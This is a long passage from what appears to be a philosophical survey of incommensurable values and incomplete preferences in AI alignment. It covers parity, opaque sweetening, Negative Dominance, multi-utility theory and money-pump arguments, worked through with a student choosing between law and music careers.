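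In Anderson's remaining case, which is the most important for AI, goods play such different roles in deliberation that it makes no sense to compare them directly. If a man can save his dying mother only by giving up a friendship, Anderson thinks he should ask what he owes to his mother and to his friend. Putting both on one scale would treat love for a mother and love for a friend as different amounts of the same attitude. Chang replies that comparison involves much less than this. One friendship can be better than another in every respect even though there is no unit of friendship, and a person can compare options without maximising anything, by choosing one that is good enough.

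Chang's reply defends comparison in general, but not a scalar reward, which does assign every good a number and which training maximises. Preference orderings are easier to defend, because the man can judge that he owes more to his mother, and then prefer to save her, without measuring anything. But his preference would be the same if he had compared the welfare at stake or loved her more. These reasons would lead to different preferences if, for example, his mother begged him not to give up the friendship, and nobody could predict his new preference from the old one alone.

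### Regret and irreplaceable loss

People often regret what they gave up even when they are sure they chose well. According to Hooker (1996), many philosophers believe that only pluralism can make sense of this regret. A commentary in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service sets out the argument, which comes from Michael Stocker. If the good a person gave up is of the same kind as the greater good she chose, it offers nothing that the greater good lacks, so she has nothing to regret. So if such regret is rational, there must be several kinds of good.

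Hurka (1996) rejects this argument. He holds that we can reasonably regret giving up a good if it is a different instance from the one we chose, even if both are of the same kind. Suppose we can give Ben 10 units of pleasure or Cara 5, and we choose Ben. Even if pleasure is the only thing of value, we can reasonably regret that Cara gets nothing. As McIntyre (1996) explains, Hurka bases this on a general view about how to divide our love among good things: "more for the greater good, but still some for the lesser good".

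Hooker considers Hurka's case conclusive. Stocker, in a reply that the Brown Electronic Article Review Service also published, agrees that the regret is rational but maintains that it requires plural values. Neither side's argument supports preference gaps, since both sides assume that the 10 units are the greater good and that we should choose them. Rational regret might be evidence for pluralism, but it is compatible with a complete ranking.

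James Griffin points out that what we lose in a moral dilemma is often irreplaceable, in that nothing we gain makes up for it. He thinks philosophers easily mistake this for incommensurability. But irreplaceable losses also occur in easy choices, such as the one between ice creams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of *Sophie's Choice*, in which a Nazi guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. It is hard to imagine a worse loss, yet the two options may be equally bad, with equally strong obligations on each side.

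A preference ordering does not record such losses, whether or not it has gaps. Suppose the student choosing between law and music gives equal weight to financial security and artistic expression, and each career is scored on the two in that order. A well-paid legal career at (16, 0) is then worth 8, while ordinary law at (10, 0) and music at (0, 10) are each worth 5. Choosing the well-paid career over either alternative gains 3 units of utility. She gives up nothing if the alternative was ordinary law, but she gives up all her artistic expression if it was music.

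A vector-valued reward shows this difference because it keeps the scores separate. To show Cara's loss as well, it would need an entry for each person, even if pleasure were the only value. Hurka's view also requires ratios of value, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities do not provide because their zero point is arbitrary. We cannot conclude from them that one good is worth twice as much as another, or that its loss deserves twice as much regret.

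### Settling a hard choice by commitment

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. On a view Chang developed in other work, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the student could do more than choose arbitrarily. She distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts about the options, from will-based reasons, which people create. When two options are on a par, given reasons do not settle the choice. The student can then create a reason for one option by committing to it. That reason would also count in the option's favour if he faced the same choice again.

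Wang agrees that people can resolve a hard choice without learning anything new, but does not rely on will-based reasons. People can also moderate their desires or reorder their priorities. Either way, if deliberation leads the student to prefer joining the Free French, he has partly changed who he is, and Wang thinks the choice has a significance that a coin toss would lack.

Describing this process takes two orderings, because the student has a gap between law and music before she commits herself and a preference afterwards. Suppose she begins with weights on security from 0.4 to 0.6 and then commits herself to music. We might represent her commitment by narrowing the range to 0.4–0.45.

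| Career | Worth at w = 0.4 | Worth at w = 0.45 | Compared with music before | Compared with music after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music (0, 10) | 6 | 5.5 | – | – |
| Law (10, 0) | 4 | 4.5 | Unranked | Music preferred |
| Law (10.5, 0) | 4.2 | 4.725 | Unranked | Music preferred |
| Law (16, 0) | 6.4 | 7.2 | Law preferred | Law preferred |

The commitment fills gaps in her preferences without reversing any she already had, which fits Chang's idea that will-based reasons apply only where given reasons do not settle the matter. On Rabinowicz's account of parity, she has adopted one of several permissible preferences.

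But the same two orderings would describe a student who discovered that music had mattered more to her all along, or one whose parents wore her down until she agreed with them. They show that a gap closed and not how. The narrower range also applies to every choice between security and artistic expression, whereas a student who commits herself to the clarinet may be no keener than before to spend her savings on paintings. A defender of preferences could add a third score for keeping one's commitments. This would give the right ranking if commitments do provide reasons, but whether they do is a question about value that no ordering can answer. (Broome accepts that a decision can sometimes create value but doubts that it always does.)

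### Orderings as the result of reasoning

The difficulty with friendship, obligation and commitment is that people can have the same preferences for different reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond by treating preferences as something people construct. They model human decisions in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide.

1. **Evaluate.** A separate procedure assesses or ranks the options for each evaluative concept, such as helpfulness or beauty.
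2. **Commensurate.** Another procedure combines these assessments, as far as possible, into a preference ordering suited to the context. It may attach justifications for the trade-offs, and it leaves some pairs unranked.
3. **Decide.** The person chooses an action or plan in light of that ordering, which may be incomplete.

In the student's case, the first stage produces the scores for security and artistic expression, the second applies her range of weights, and the third picks a career. The incomplete ordering therefore comes from the second stage, and the model still includes the values that produced it. If she hears of a job teaching music in a school, she can evaluate it in the same way, whereas a list of her past preferences might not include anything like it.

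The first stage can take a lot of thought. Judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brings that closer, and judging whether a research paper is novel requires knowing the field. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such concepts "thick", the philosophers' term for concepts that both describe and evaluate, and regard "preference" as thin by comparison.

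They present the three stages as a description of people, who often skip them and act from habit, rather than as a design for AI systems. But they note that reinforcement learning with several objectives has the same structure. The entries in a vector-valued reward act as evaluations, a rule such as lexicographic priority combines them, and a planning or learning algorithm finds the policy. The structure guarantees little, however, since a designer can choose a second-stage rule that no user would endorse.

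Edelman and colleagues go further and call for "thick models of value", a broad class of models that constrain what can count as a value and represent how values support one another. They want such models to do three things that preference orderings do badly: separate values from cravings, fads and outside pressure; represent shared norms and goals; and apply existing values to new situations. For example, if someone puts career before relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or is giving in to social pressure.

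Economists who work with preferences have long known about this problem. Some exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, and others use "laundered" preferences, which they correct for bias. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody must still decide what counts as addiction or bias, and that preferences alone cannot settle this. Similarly, they argue that a researcher might test whether a person values integrity by asking her to choose between telling the truth and being kind, but only a researcher who already understands integrity would think of that comparison.

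These arguments show that a set of preferences is not enough by itself, but they do not show that preferences are dispensable. Thick models are also less developed in practice, and Edelman and colleagues describe them as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, likewise recommends attaching to each preference people's reasons for it. Li also worries that if communities must articulate their own values for AI developers, those with less social infrastructure for doing so may be represented worse.

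### Berlin's objection and the appeal to norms

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri calls incomplete orderings "a real improvement over naive scalar optimization" but denies that they answer Isaiah Berlin. He reads Berlin as saying that there are no right weights for liberty, equality and mercy, so the difficulty is not that we have yet to find them. An incomplete ordering can accommodate this, but in his view it only postpones the conflict until the system acts.

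Written principles do not avoid the problem, because an instruction to be helpful and harmless only names two aims that can conflict. Spizzirri adds that the objectives may change meaning. Developers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. If the system later becomes able to give clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers, "transparency" covers two different things, and an ordering built on the old scores cannot distinguish them.

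The point about changing concepts is good and supports models that allow evaluations to be revised. The point about action is weaker, because Sen's standard lets an agent pick arbitrarily among maximal options. If Berlin is right that nothing settles such a conflict, an ordering is not defective for leaving it unsettled.

Still, picking is easier to accept when the result affects only the chooser. In *Problems of Incommensurability*, Boot describes a disease with a serious and a milder form. Each form has 500 patients, and the budget covers only 500 treatments. Patients with the serious form need treatment more, but each would gain only one quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health), while each patient with the milder form would gain two. Boot argues that if neither need nor benefit is definitely more important and no determinate weights exist, either policy is incompletely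 justified. An incomplete ordering represents this situation correctly, but it provides no reason that could be given to the untreated patients for treating the other group instead.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with norms for their social roles, such as the standards of a good assistant, instead of with anyone's preferences. Wang objects that these norms can also make options incommensurable. Boot's example of a health service illustrates this, since the service is supposed both to treat those in greatest need and to do as much good as it can. Li's discussion of nurses and physicians provides another example. They emphasise different parts of care but share the principles of autonomy, justice, beneficence and non-maleficence, which can conflict within either role.

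The problem also arises without disagreement. Wang imagines ethics experts who all agree, and are certain, that several ways of weighing the relevant values are permissible and none is uniquely correct. A system aligned with their shared view would still face options it could not rank. Wang also expects preferences to remain important, since data on people's choices are abundant and the alternatives are less democratic because they depend more on experts.

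Wang shows that replacing preferences with norms does not remove the need for incomplete orderings. If a hospital adopts a rule that puts need before benefit, a system that follows the rule will have no gap in Boot's case, but whoever wrote the rule first had to choose between need and benefit. This does not refute the proposal of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who never claim that norms rank everything. They recommend norms for other reasons, including that people's preferences change and that norms can take account of more than one person's interests.

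## Choosing between unranked options under risk

A student who has no preference between law and music still has to choose a career. Sen's rule lets her choose any maximal career. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which lets her choose a career only if it is best on at least one admissible utility function. If law and music are the only options, both rules let her choose either. The rules can differ on a third career that falls between the two, and the difference matters more when a coin toss is also an option.

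### A compromise that is never best

The third career is a compromise, such as teaching music in a school, which scores 4.9 on both security and artistic expression. As before, the weight w on security can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Career | Worth at w = 0.4 | Worth at w = 0.5 | Worth at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (10, 0) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Music (0, 10) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Compromise (4.9, 4.9) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

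The compromise is worth more than law at w = 0.4 and more than music at w = 0.6, so she doesn't prefer either one to it. That makes the compromise maximal, and so maximality permits it. But Levi's rule forbids it, because at every weight either law or music is worth at least 5, so the compromise is never the best of the three.

Levi designed his rule for people who are uncertain which value function is correct. Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, considers applying it to people whose values conflict, and finds the result implausible. The student may choose the compromise when law is the only alternative, and also when music is, so it is odd that she may not choose it when both are available. This violates a condition on choice that Sen called γ. (Levi's rule also violates Sen's condition β, on which two options that are both permissible in a small set must both be permissible or both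 impermissible in a larger one. But maximality violates β too, because adding a slightly better-paid legal career rules out the original legal career and not music.)

Levi's rule looks better if each weight stands for a preference that the student could permissibly have, because the compromise is not the best career under any such preference. It also looks better if the weights are ways of making "better" precise, since it is then definite that some other career is better than the compromise, though not which one. But a student who is simply torn between her values may have a good reason to compromise, because the compromise never falls more than 1.1 points short of the best career, whereas law or music can fall 2 points short, depending on the weight.

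The two rules agree when people can choose any lottery over their options. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, shows that the maximal options are then exactly those that maximise expected utility for some function in the set, provided that the set is compact and every function in it respects the person's strict preferences. In the student's case, a coin toss between law and music is worth 5 at every weight, so she prefers it to the compromise, which is then no longer maximal. The condition on strict preferences matters at the ends of her range. She prefers the legal career scoring (15, 0) to music, but the two tie at w = 0.4, so Levi's rule would let her choose music unless it also required her choice to be maximal.

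Chang requires more than Sen does for a choice to be justified. Under her view, called comparativism, some positive relation must hold between the options. The student can therefore justify choosing either law or music if they are on a par, but neither if they are incomparable, even though maximality still permits both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a main attraction of parity. Followers of Sen can reply that a choice needs no further justification when nothing available is better. A multi-utility theorist has a strong motive to side with Sen, because she could not tell from the ordering alone which choices Chang would count as justified. Comparativism also doesn't settle whether the student may choose the compromise. On Rabinowicz's account, the compromise is on a par with both law and music, yet every permissible preference ranks one of those two above it.

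### Opaque sweetening

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) described a puzzle about people who do not know which of several unranked outcomes they will get. In a version with careers, a fair coin decides the result of each act.

| Act | Heads | Tails | Expected worth at every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetened | Law (10.5, 0) | Music (0, 10.5) | 5.25 |
| Plain | Music (0, 10) | Law (10, 0) | 5 |

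The weights cancel because each act gives an even chance of either kind of career. The sweetened act is worth (10.5w + 10.5(1 − w))/2 = 5.25 whatever w is. Multi-utility theory therefore requires the student to prefer the sweetened act. Yet she knows that, however the coin lands, the career she gets and the one the plain act would have given her will be unranked. On heads she gets a slightly improved legal career instead of music, and on tails a slightly improved musical career instead of law.

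To argue that the sweetened act is required, Hare first swaps the sides of the coin, so that heads gives the improved musical career and tails the improved legal one. The swapped act has a better result than the plain act whichever way the coin lands. Since the coin is fair, it should not matter which side gives which career, so the original sweetened act must be better than the plain act too.

Ralf Bader reaches the same verdict in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome a higher chance. Bader argues that we should prefer dominant lotteries even when some outcomes are unranked. His argument does not depend on expected utility. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, point out that the leading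 theories that permit aversion to risk also respect stochastic dominance.

The case against requiring the sweetened act rests on a principle Hare called Recognition, which is that you may choose either option if there is no state of the world in which you would prefer one's result to the other's. Miriam Schoenfield defends a version of it, as do Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. Schoenfield objects that the requirement would force people to make choices they are certain will not improve value, and calls this an "expected-value fetish". Another argument is that the student would not prefer the sweetened act if she were fully informed and had seen the coin land, so it seems that she need not prefer it now.

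In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) answer that people should not always adopt the attitudes of their better-informed selves. If one act gives a $1 bonus on heads and another gives it on tails, you should be indifferent between them now, even though you know you will not be once the coin has landed. A defender of the plain act would have to explain why lacking a preference is different from lacking indifference.

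They also offer a positive argument based on transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets us ignore any state in which two gambles have the same result. The argument uses four gambles over three equally likely states, where failure is a career scoring (0, 0).

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Law | Music | Failure |
| G2 | Failure | Music | Law |
| G3 | Music | Failure | Law |
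| G4 | Music | Law | Failure |

G1 and G2 differ only in which of two equally likely states gives law and which gives failure. Law is at least as good as failure on every value, so the student can compare them and should not care which state gives which. For the same reason, she should be indifferent between G2 and G3, which swap music and failure, and between G3 and G4, which swap law and failure. By transitivity, she should be indifferent between G1 and G4, which differ only in that law and music are swapped. So it should not matter to her which side of a coin gives law and which gives music, which is what Hare's argument assumed.

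Someone might object that this tacitly assumes stochastic dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reply that they assume the irrelevance of states only where one outcome is at least as good as the other on every value. They add that anyone who rejects even this limited assumption must give up most ordinary reasoning about chances.

Lederman has found that Recognition gives implausible results even when each gamble affects only one value. Suppose a student's career scores (10, 10) for security and artistic expression, and she must accept one of two gambles on the same coin. One changes only her security, to 6 on heads and 14 on tails, and the other changes only her artistic expression, to 7 on heads and 15 on tails. If she values each score linearly and is neutral about risk, the security gamble is as good as keeping (10, 10) and the artistic gamble is as good as a certain (10, 11). She should therefore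 prefer the artistic gamble. But the gambles' results are unranked whether the coin lands heads or tails, so Recognition permits her to take either.

The arguments for the sweetened act are stronger. Multi-utility theorists must accept that people can be required to choose an act even when they are sure they do not prefer its result, but they keep stochastic dominance, which matters much more to them than Recognition.

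### A lottery preferred to the compromise, though neither prize is

The coin toss between law and music raises a harder problem, because the student must prefer it to the compromise even though she prefers neither law nor music to the compromise. Her preferences violate the principle that if a person prefers one lottery to another, she prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second. Lederman (2023) calls this principle Negative Dominance in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*.

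Opaque sweetening does not violate Negative Dominance, because the student prefers one prize of the sweetened act, the improved legal career, to one prize of the plain act, the ordinary legal career, even though the two occur on different sides of the coin. Bader's defence of stochastic dominance therefore gives no reason to reject Negative Dominance, and Lederman proves that a theory can include both principles.

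The principle is attractive because a person who does not care about gambling for its own sake should prefer a lottery only for what she might win. Under maximality, the student may choose law, music or the compromise when all three are on offer. But if a coin toss between law and music replaces those two options, she must reject the compromise. Levi's rule avoids this oddity because it already forbids the compromise when all three are on offer. A multi-utility theorist who adopts the rule for this advantage must also accept its violation of γ.

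The consequences look worse when the student compares a career that is certain to score (5, 5) with a lottery that gives a 60% chance of (4.8, 4.8), a 20% chance of (12, 0) and a 20% chance of (0, 12). The lottery has an expected value of 5.28 at every weight, so she must prefer it. Yet it gives her a 60% chance of a career worse than (5, 5) and no chance of one she prefers to (5, 5). Ryan Doody raises this kind of objection in *Parity, prospects, and predominance* against theories that compare only the probabilities of outcomes, and Lederman gives an example with the same structure.

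The verdict on the coin toss relied on the assumption that a lottery is worth its average scores. Lederman shows that if we keep independence, dropping this assumption for lotteries whose prizes differ on both values is not enough to save Negative Dominance. His example is Mira, who collects matchsticks and marbles, values each linearly and is neutral about risk. She has no preference between keeping what she owns and making a trade in which she gains four of one and loses two of the other. In the argument below, (matchsticks, marbles) gives the changes in her collection.

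1. Mira is indifferent between keeping what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same is true of four marbles.
2. By independence, she is indifferent between keeping what she has and a lottery with equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. We improve the lottery by adding four marbles to (−4, 0) and four matchsticks to (0, −4). She prefers the improved lottery to what she has.
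4. Two of the improved prizes, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of either is as good as their average, (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in marbles and average (4, −2).
5. By independence again, the improved lottery is as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2). So she prefers this coin toss to what she has, although she prefers neither of its prizes.

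The steps average only over prizes that differ in one respect. Lederman also proves more general versions that weaken the assumptions of linear value and risk neutrality. Since every multi-utility representation satisfies independence, a multi-utility theorist who accepts Mira's preferences has to reject Negative Dominance.

### Giving up Negative Dominance or independence

Francis and Gustafsson think we should be glad to reject Negative Dominance. They describe a job offer with two possible packages. The plain package is $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The mystery package gives an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. It averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values pay and vacation linearly should prefer the plain package, even if she does not prefer it to either possible outcome of the mystery package. They criticize Negative Dominance for an "overall-ranking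 fetish", because it depends only on how whole outcomes compare and not on the considerations, here pay and vacation, that make people prefer them.

The example is persuasive, but part of its appeal may come from an ordinary dislike of risk, which also favours the plain package. In the student's case, a dislike of risk has the opposite effect and favours the certain compromise, and the violation of Negative Dominance is harder to accept.

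Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker principle that may explain why Negative Dominance seems so compelling. It says that one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some prize of the better lottery beats some prize of the other. The student's coin toss meets this condition, since at every weight either law or music is worth more than the compromise. So does any lottery with a higher expected worth than another at every weight, because its average could not be higher if none of its prizes were worth more than any of the other's. The weaker principle suits people who explain gaps by vagueness. They can hold that the toss is definitely better than the compromise, though it is indefinite which prize makes it so. Lederman grants this, but adds that people who believe in genuine gaps in value cannot use the explanation. Those people could instead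 say that every permissible preference favours the toss, which supports the same verdict without any vagueness.

The alternative is to keep Negative Dominance and give up independence, and Lederman constructs a theory that does this. Under the theory, a lottery is as good as its average only when all of its prizes are ranked against one another. An even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) is then as good as a certain (1, 1), but an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4) is not. The theory respects stochastic dominance and is consistent with Mira's preferences. But accepting it means abandoning the multi-utility view, because without independence no set of expected utility functions represents the preferences. The theory also does not explain why risk-neutral people should violate independence. The usual reasons for violating it come from risk aversion, which most of its defenders regard as permissible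 but not required. Lederman does not choose between the two responses.

Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti instead represent preferences by intervals of utility. According to Evren, one of their axioms rules out cases in which a person prefers an even lottery over two options to a third when all three are unranked. The student's preferences have this pattern, so the theory cannot describe them. The theory also typically violates independence, and Lederman notes that an axiom closely related to one of theirs conflicts with stochastic dominance.

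### Lotteries that affect several people

Rejecting independence does not avoid every conflict with Negative Dominance. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney and colleagues derive a conflict from a principle about people's prospects, and their 2025 revision, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, relies on the same principle.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Different careers | Ana law, Ben music | Ana music, Ben law |
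| Same career | Both law, slightly better paid | Both music |

Each person has an even chance of law or music under either lottery, but the same-career lottery gives both of them better prospects because it makes law slightly better paid. According to a principle called Personal Good, a lottery is better overall if it gives some people stochastically dominant prospects and everyone else equally good ones, as long as nobody's chance of existing changes. So the same-career lottery is better. But if law and music are unranked, neither of its outcomes seems better than either outcome of the other lottery. For example, the outcome in which both become lawyers may be better for Ana than the one in which she is a lawyer and Ben is a musician, but Ben's two careers are unranked against each other. Negative Dominance then implies that the same-career lottery is not better.

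Multi-utility theory agrees with Personal Good that the same-career lottery is better. If the better-paid legal career scores 10.5 and we add Ana's and Ben's scores, the same-career lottery is worth between 10.2 and 10.3, depending on the weight, and the different-careers lottery is worth 10. Lederman's theory without independence keeps Negative Dominance, so anyone who extends it to several people must reject Personal Good or deny that the outcomes are unranked. Some egalitarians already reject Personal Good because it ignores how equal the outcomes are. That does not obviously justify rejecting it here, since it favours the lottery that gives both people the same career.

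The drawback of keeping Negative Dominance is clearest in population ethics, where theorists compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. A common approach subtracts a critical level from a measure of each person's lifetime welfare and adds up the results. If several critical levels are admissible, each gives a utility function, and many populations of different sizes are unranked. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, prove that a multi-utility theory must take this form if it satisfies Personal Good and some basic axioms. They also prove that adding Negative Dominance leaves only one admissible critical level, which makes the ordering complete.

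In their example, one lottery gives an even chance that three people exist or that only one does. The other guarantees two people, with a coin toss deciding who the second is. Everyone who exists has the same welfare. We can arrange the lotteries so that each possible person has the same chance of existing in both, and Personal Good then implies that the lotteries are equally good. If we raise one person's welfare slightly in the first lottery, it becomes better than the second. Negative Dominance then implies that one of the first lottery's possible populations is at least as good as a population of two, so these populations cannot all be unranked.

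Tarsney and colleagues present their results as an argument for completeness, but they think the most natural reply for believers in gaps is to reject Negative Dominance. They also show that completeness does not always reconcile Negative Dominance with Personal Good, because the two conflict in some infinite cases even when every outcome is ranked. In their example, each possible person, if they exist, has a two-thirds chance of a good life under one lottery and a one-third chance under another. But the population roughly doubles from each state to the next, and the people added each time, who slightly outnumber all the rest, have bad lives under the first lottery and good lives under the second. Total welfare is therefore certain to be −1 under the first lottery, even though it is better for everyone, and 1 under the second.

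Lederman thinks the puzzle about Mira should make us only a little more confident in completeness. A life's value depends on what it contains, such as friendship and achievement, while comparisons between lotteries may be less orderly. We can easily rank bundles of dollar bills even if there is no correct ranking of the gambles in a casino. On this view, a difficulty about the coin toss is weak evidence about whether a career in law is better than a career in music.

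## Sequences of choices and the money-pump objection

Maximality determines which careers the student may choose on a single occasion. But a person who chooses a maximal option every time can still end up with something worse than she had at the start. Bewley calls this the usual argument against incomplete preferences, and those who accept it conclude that rational preferences are complete.

### Two swaps that leave the student worse off

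Suppose the student already has the slightly better-paid legal career, improved law, at (10.5, 0). Her weights on security range from 0.4 to 0.6, so music at (0, 10) is unranked against both this career and plain law at (10, 0).

1. Someone offers her music in exchange for improved law. She prefers neither, so she may accept.
2. Someone then offers her plain law in exchange for music. Again she prefers neither, so she may accept.
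3. She now has plain law, although she prefers improved law and could have kept it.

In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, she would then pay a little to get back the career she started with, and the sequence could begin again. An agent who can lose money this way is a money pump.

The student is permitted, but not required, to make these swaps. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls a pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. He argues that people with cyclic preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, face forcing pumps. The student's two swaps are not forcing, so they would be an unreliable way to exploit her. She might refuse the second swap and keep the music, and the exploiter would have gained only a different career to trade.

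The swaps can harm her only because her preference gap persists despite a small loss of pay. Gustafsson points out that if we replaced every indifference in a complete ordering with a gap and changed nothing else, the agent would be no easier to exploit than before. The small improvement argument therefore relies on the same insensitivity to small changes that exposes her to the pump.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

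Gustafsson builds a forcing money pump in two stages. He first argues that the student makes a mistake when she gives up improved law for music, even if she then keeps the music.

1. It is irrational to end up knowingly with plain law when she could have kept improved law for nothing.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
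3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. Once the student has music, she can no longer reach improved law, so it is not irrational to take plain law.
4. The irrational choice must therefore be giving up improved law for music.
5. Whether that choice is rational cannot depend on what she will in fact do later. It is irrational even if she keeps the music.

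More generally, she should not pass up an option if that might leave her with a slightly worse version of it and could not lead to anything she prefers. This precaution protects her from the two swaps, but Gustafsson shows that it makes her vulnerable to a longer sequence. In the career version of that sequence, she has improved law and knows she will get up to four offers. The offers stop if she accepts one, and if she refuses all four, she keeps improved law.

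| Offer | Career | What she should do, working back from the last offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law (10, 0) | Accept, because refusing might lead to law at (9.5, 0) and cannot lead to anything she prefers to (10, 0) |
| 2 | Law (9.5, 0) | Either, because refusing leads to music at (0, 10), which is unranked against it |
| 3 | Music (0, 10) | Accept, because refusing might lead to music at (0, 9.5) and cannot lead to anything she prefers to (0, 10) |
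| 4 | Music (0, 9.5) | Either, because it is unranked against improved law |

She must therefore accept the first offer and take law at (10, 0), when she could have kept (10.5, 0) by refusing everything.

The argument rests on ten assumptions. One is that nobody is rational by luck, so if certain preferences would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational even if she never faces that situation. Another is that if a gap between two options remains when one is made slightly worse, it also remains when the other is made worse by some small amount.

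Most replies reject step 3, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. A student who is certain that she would keep the music seems to risk nothing by taking it. Gustafsson admits that his argument would fail if it were irrational for her to depart from such a rule later. He denies that this would be irrational, because by then she can no longer choose improved law, and only the options still open to her should count.

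He also argues that completeness is less demanding than it sounds. On his view, a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, so nobody needs a ready opinion about every pair, just as a calculator need not store every sum. This answers the objection that limited minds cannot have complete preferences, but not the pluralist objection that some comparisons produce no ranking however carefully a person makes them.

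### Keeping the status quo

Bewley's inertia assumption, that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer, blocks both pumps. The student would keep improved law if offered music, and she would refuse all four offers in the longer sequence. But Bewley regards inertia as consistent with rationality, not required by it, so his assumption explains how a person with incomplete preferences can avoid losses without implying that someone who lacks inertia is making a mistake.

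Someone who plans ahead has no obvious status quo, and Bewley offers three versions of the inertia assumption. In the first, the status quo is her existing plan, and inertia applies only to options she had given no chance of appearing. In the second, she expects the new options but can treat them as independent of the rest of her life. Bewley proves that she can then find a plan that has inertia and that no other plan beats. The third and loosest version concerns people who cannot plan for everything and change their plans only for an improvement.

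A person who follows inertia can miss gains. Suppose the student has plain law and does not know that, if she takes music, someone will offer her improved law in exchange for it. She will refuse the music and keep plain law. If she had foreseen both offers, Bewley's theory would have ruled this out, because it also requires her to adopt a plan that no other plan beats.

In Bewley's own example, someone can borrow against a future income of 3 or 5 and puts the chance of the lower income between 1/6 and 1/3. If she ignores the possibility that insurance will become available, borrowing 2 is a reasonable plan. When an insurer then offers it, she declines, because buying would not leave her better off under every probability in her range. Yet under every one of those probabilities, she would have expected to do better by borrowing slightly more and planning to buy insurance if anyone offered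 it, however unlikely the offer was.

### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a less conservative rule, under which an agent may not choose an option if it has already turned down one it prefers. The student may swap improved law for music, but she must then refuse plain law. In Gustafsson's longer sequence, once she has refused law at (10, 0) she may not take law at (9.5, 0), and once she has refused music at (0, 10) she may not take music at (0, 9.5). Under this rule, refusing the first offer can lead only to music at (0, 10) or to improved law, so she no longer needs to accept that offer as a precaution.

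Thornley argues that the rule never makes agents act against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive, they know in advance what offers they will get, and they can reason backwards from later choices. Suppose the rule forbade one option because it was worse than something the agent had turned down, and the only other option was worse still. By transitivity, both would be worse than the option turned down earlier, so an agent who foresaw this choice would not have turned that option down.

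However, the rule violates step 3. Two students can both have music and an offer of plain law, yet the rule lets only the one who never turned down improved law accept. Thornley can reply that he and Gustafsson are asking different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, and a system could follow the rule even if rationality did not require it.

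Pluralists who think that gaps are rational for people cannot avoid the issue in this way, but they have a reasonable case against step 3. Step 3 is persuasive when an agent has a preference among the remaining options, because past choices should not override that preference. The student has no preference between music and plain law, so she can base her decision on her past choice without overriding a preference.

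Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves general results about a similar rule. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable there and picks any of them that no other such plan beat earlier. Agents who follow this rule never foreseeably accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. The proofs assume that:

- the agent faces a finite tree of decisions;
- it has exact probabilities;
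- its preferences stay the same over time;
- no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity.

If the agent makes a new plan at each step, the chance of an event must also not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen shows that this last condition is unnecessary if the agent reasons backwards.

### Standing by a choice

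John Broome replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that in choosing music over law, a person also chooses music over any worse legal career. When someone later offers her plain law, she has already decided against it. She may change her mind if she repudiates her earlier choice, and Broome does not think it inherently irrational to end up worse off as a result. He does find it puzzling if she endorses both decisions at the same time. Broome (2001) gives the underlying theory in *Are intentions reasons?*, which argues that an intention requires a person to act on it unless she repudiates it, but does not give her a reason to act, and that she can repudiate it without having a reason.

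This protects the student less than Thornley's rule does, because she could repudiate her choice whenever a new offer arrived and lose a little each time. Chang's view, on which commitment creates a lasting reason, would bind her to her choice more firmly. Gustafsson also objects that requirements that apply only to a whole sequence of choices cannot guide anyone at a particular moment. Broome could answer that when someone offers the student plain law, she can tell whether she still stands by her choice of music.

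Hsieh (2007) argues in *Is Incomparability a Problem for Anyone?* that people can justifiably choose between incomparable options. The reply to the money pump, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is that someone who keeps switching careers is hardly pursuing any of them, and that success usually takes commitment. A musician may also come to care more about what music offers, so law appeals to her less than it did.

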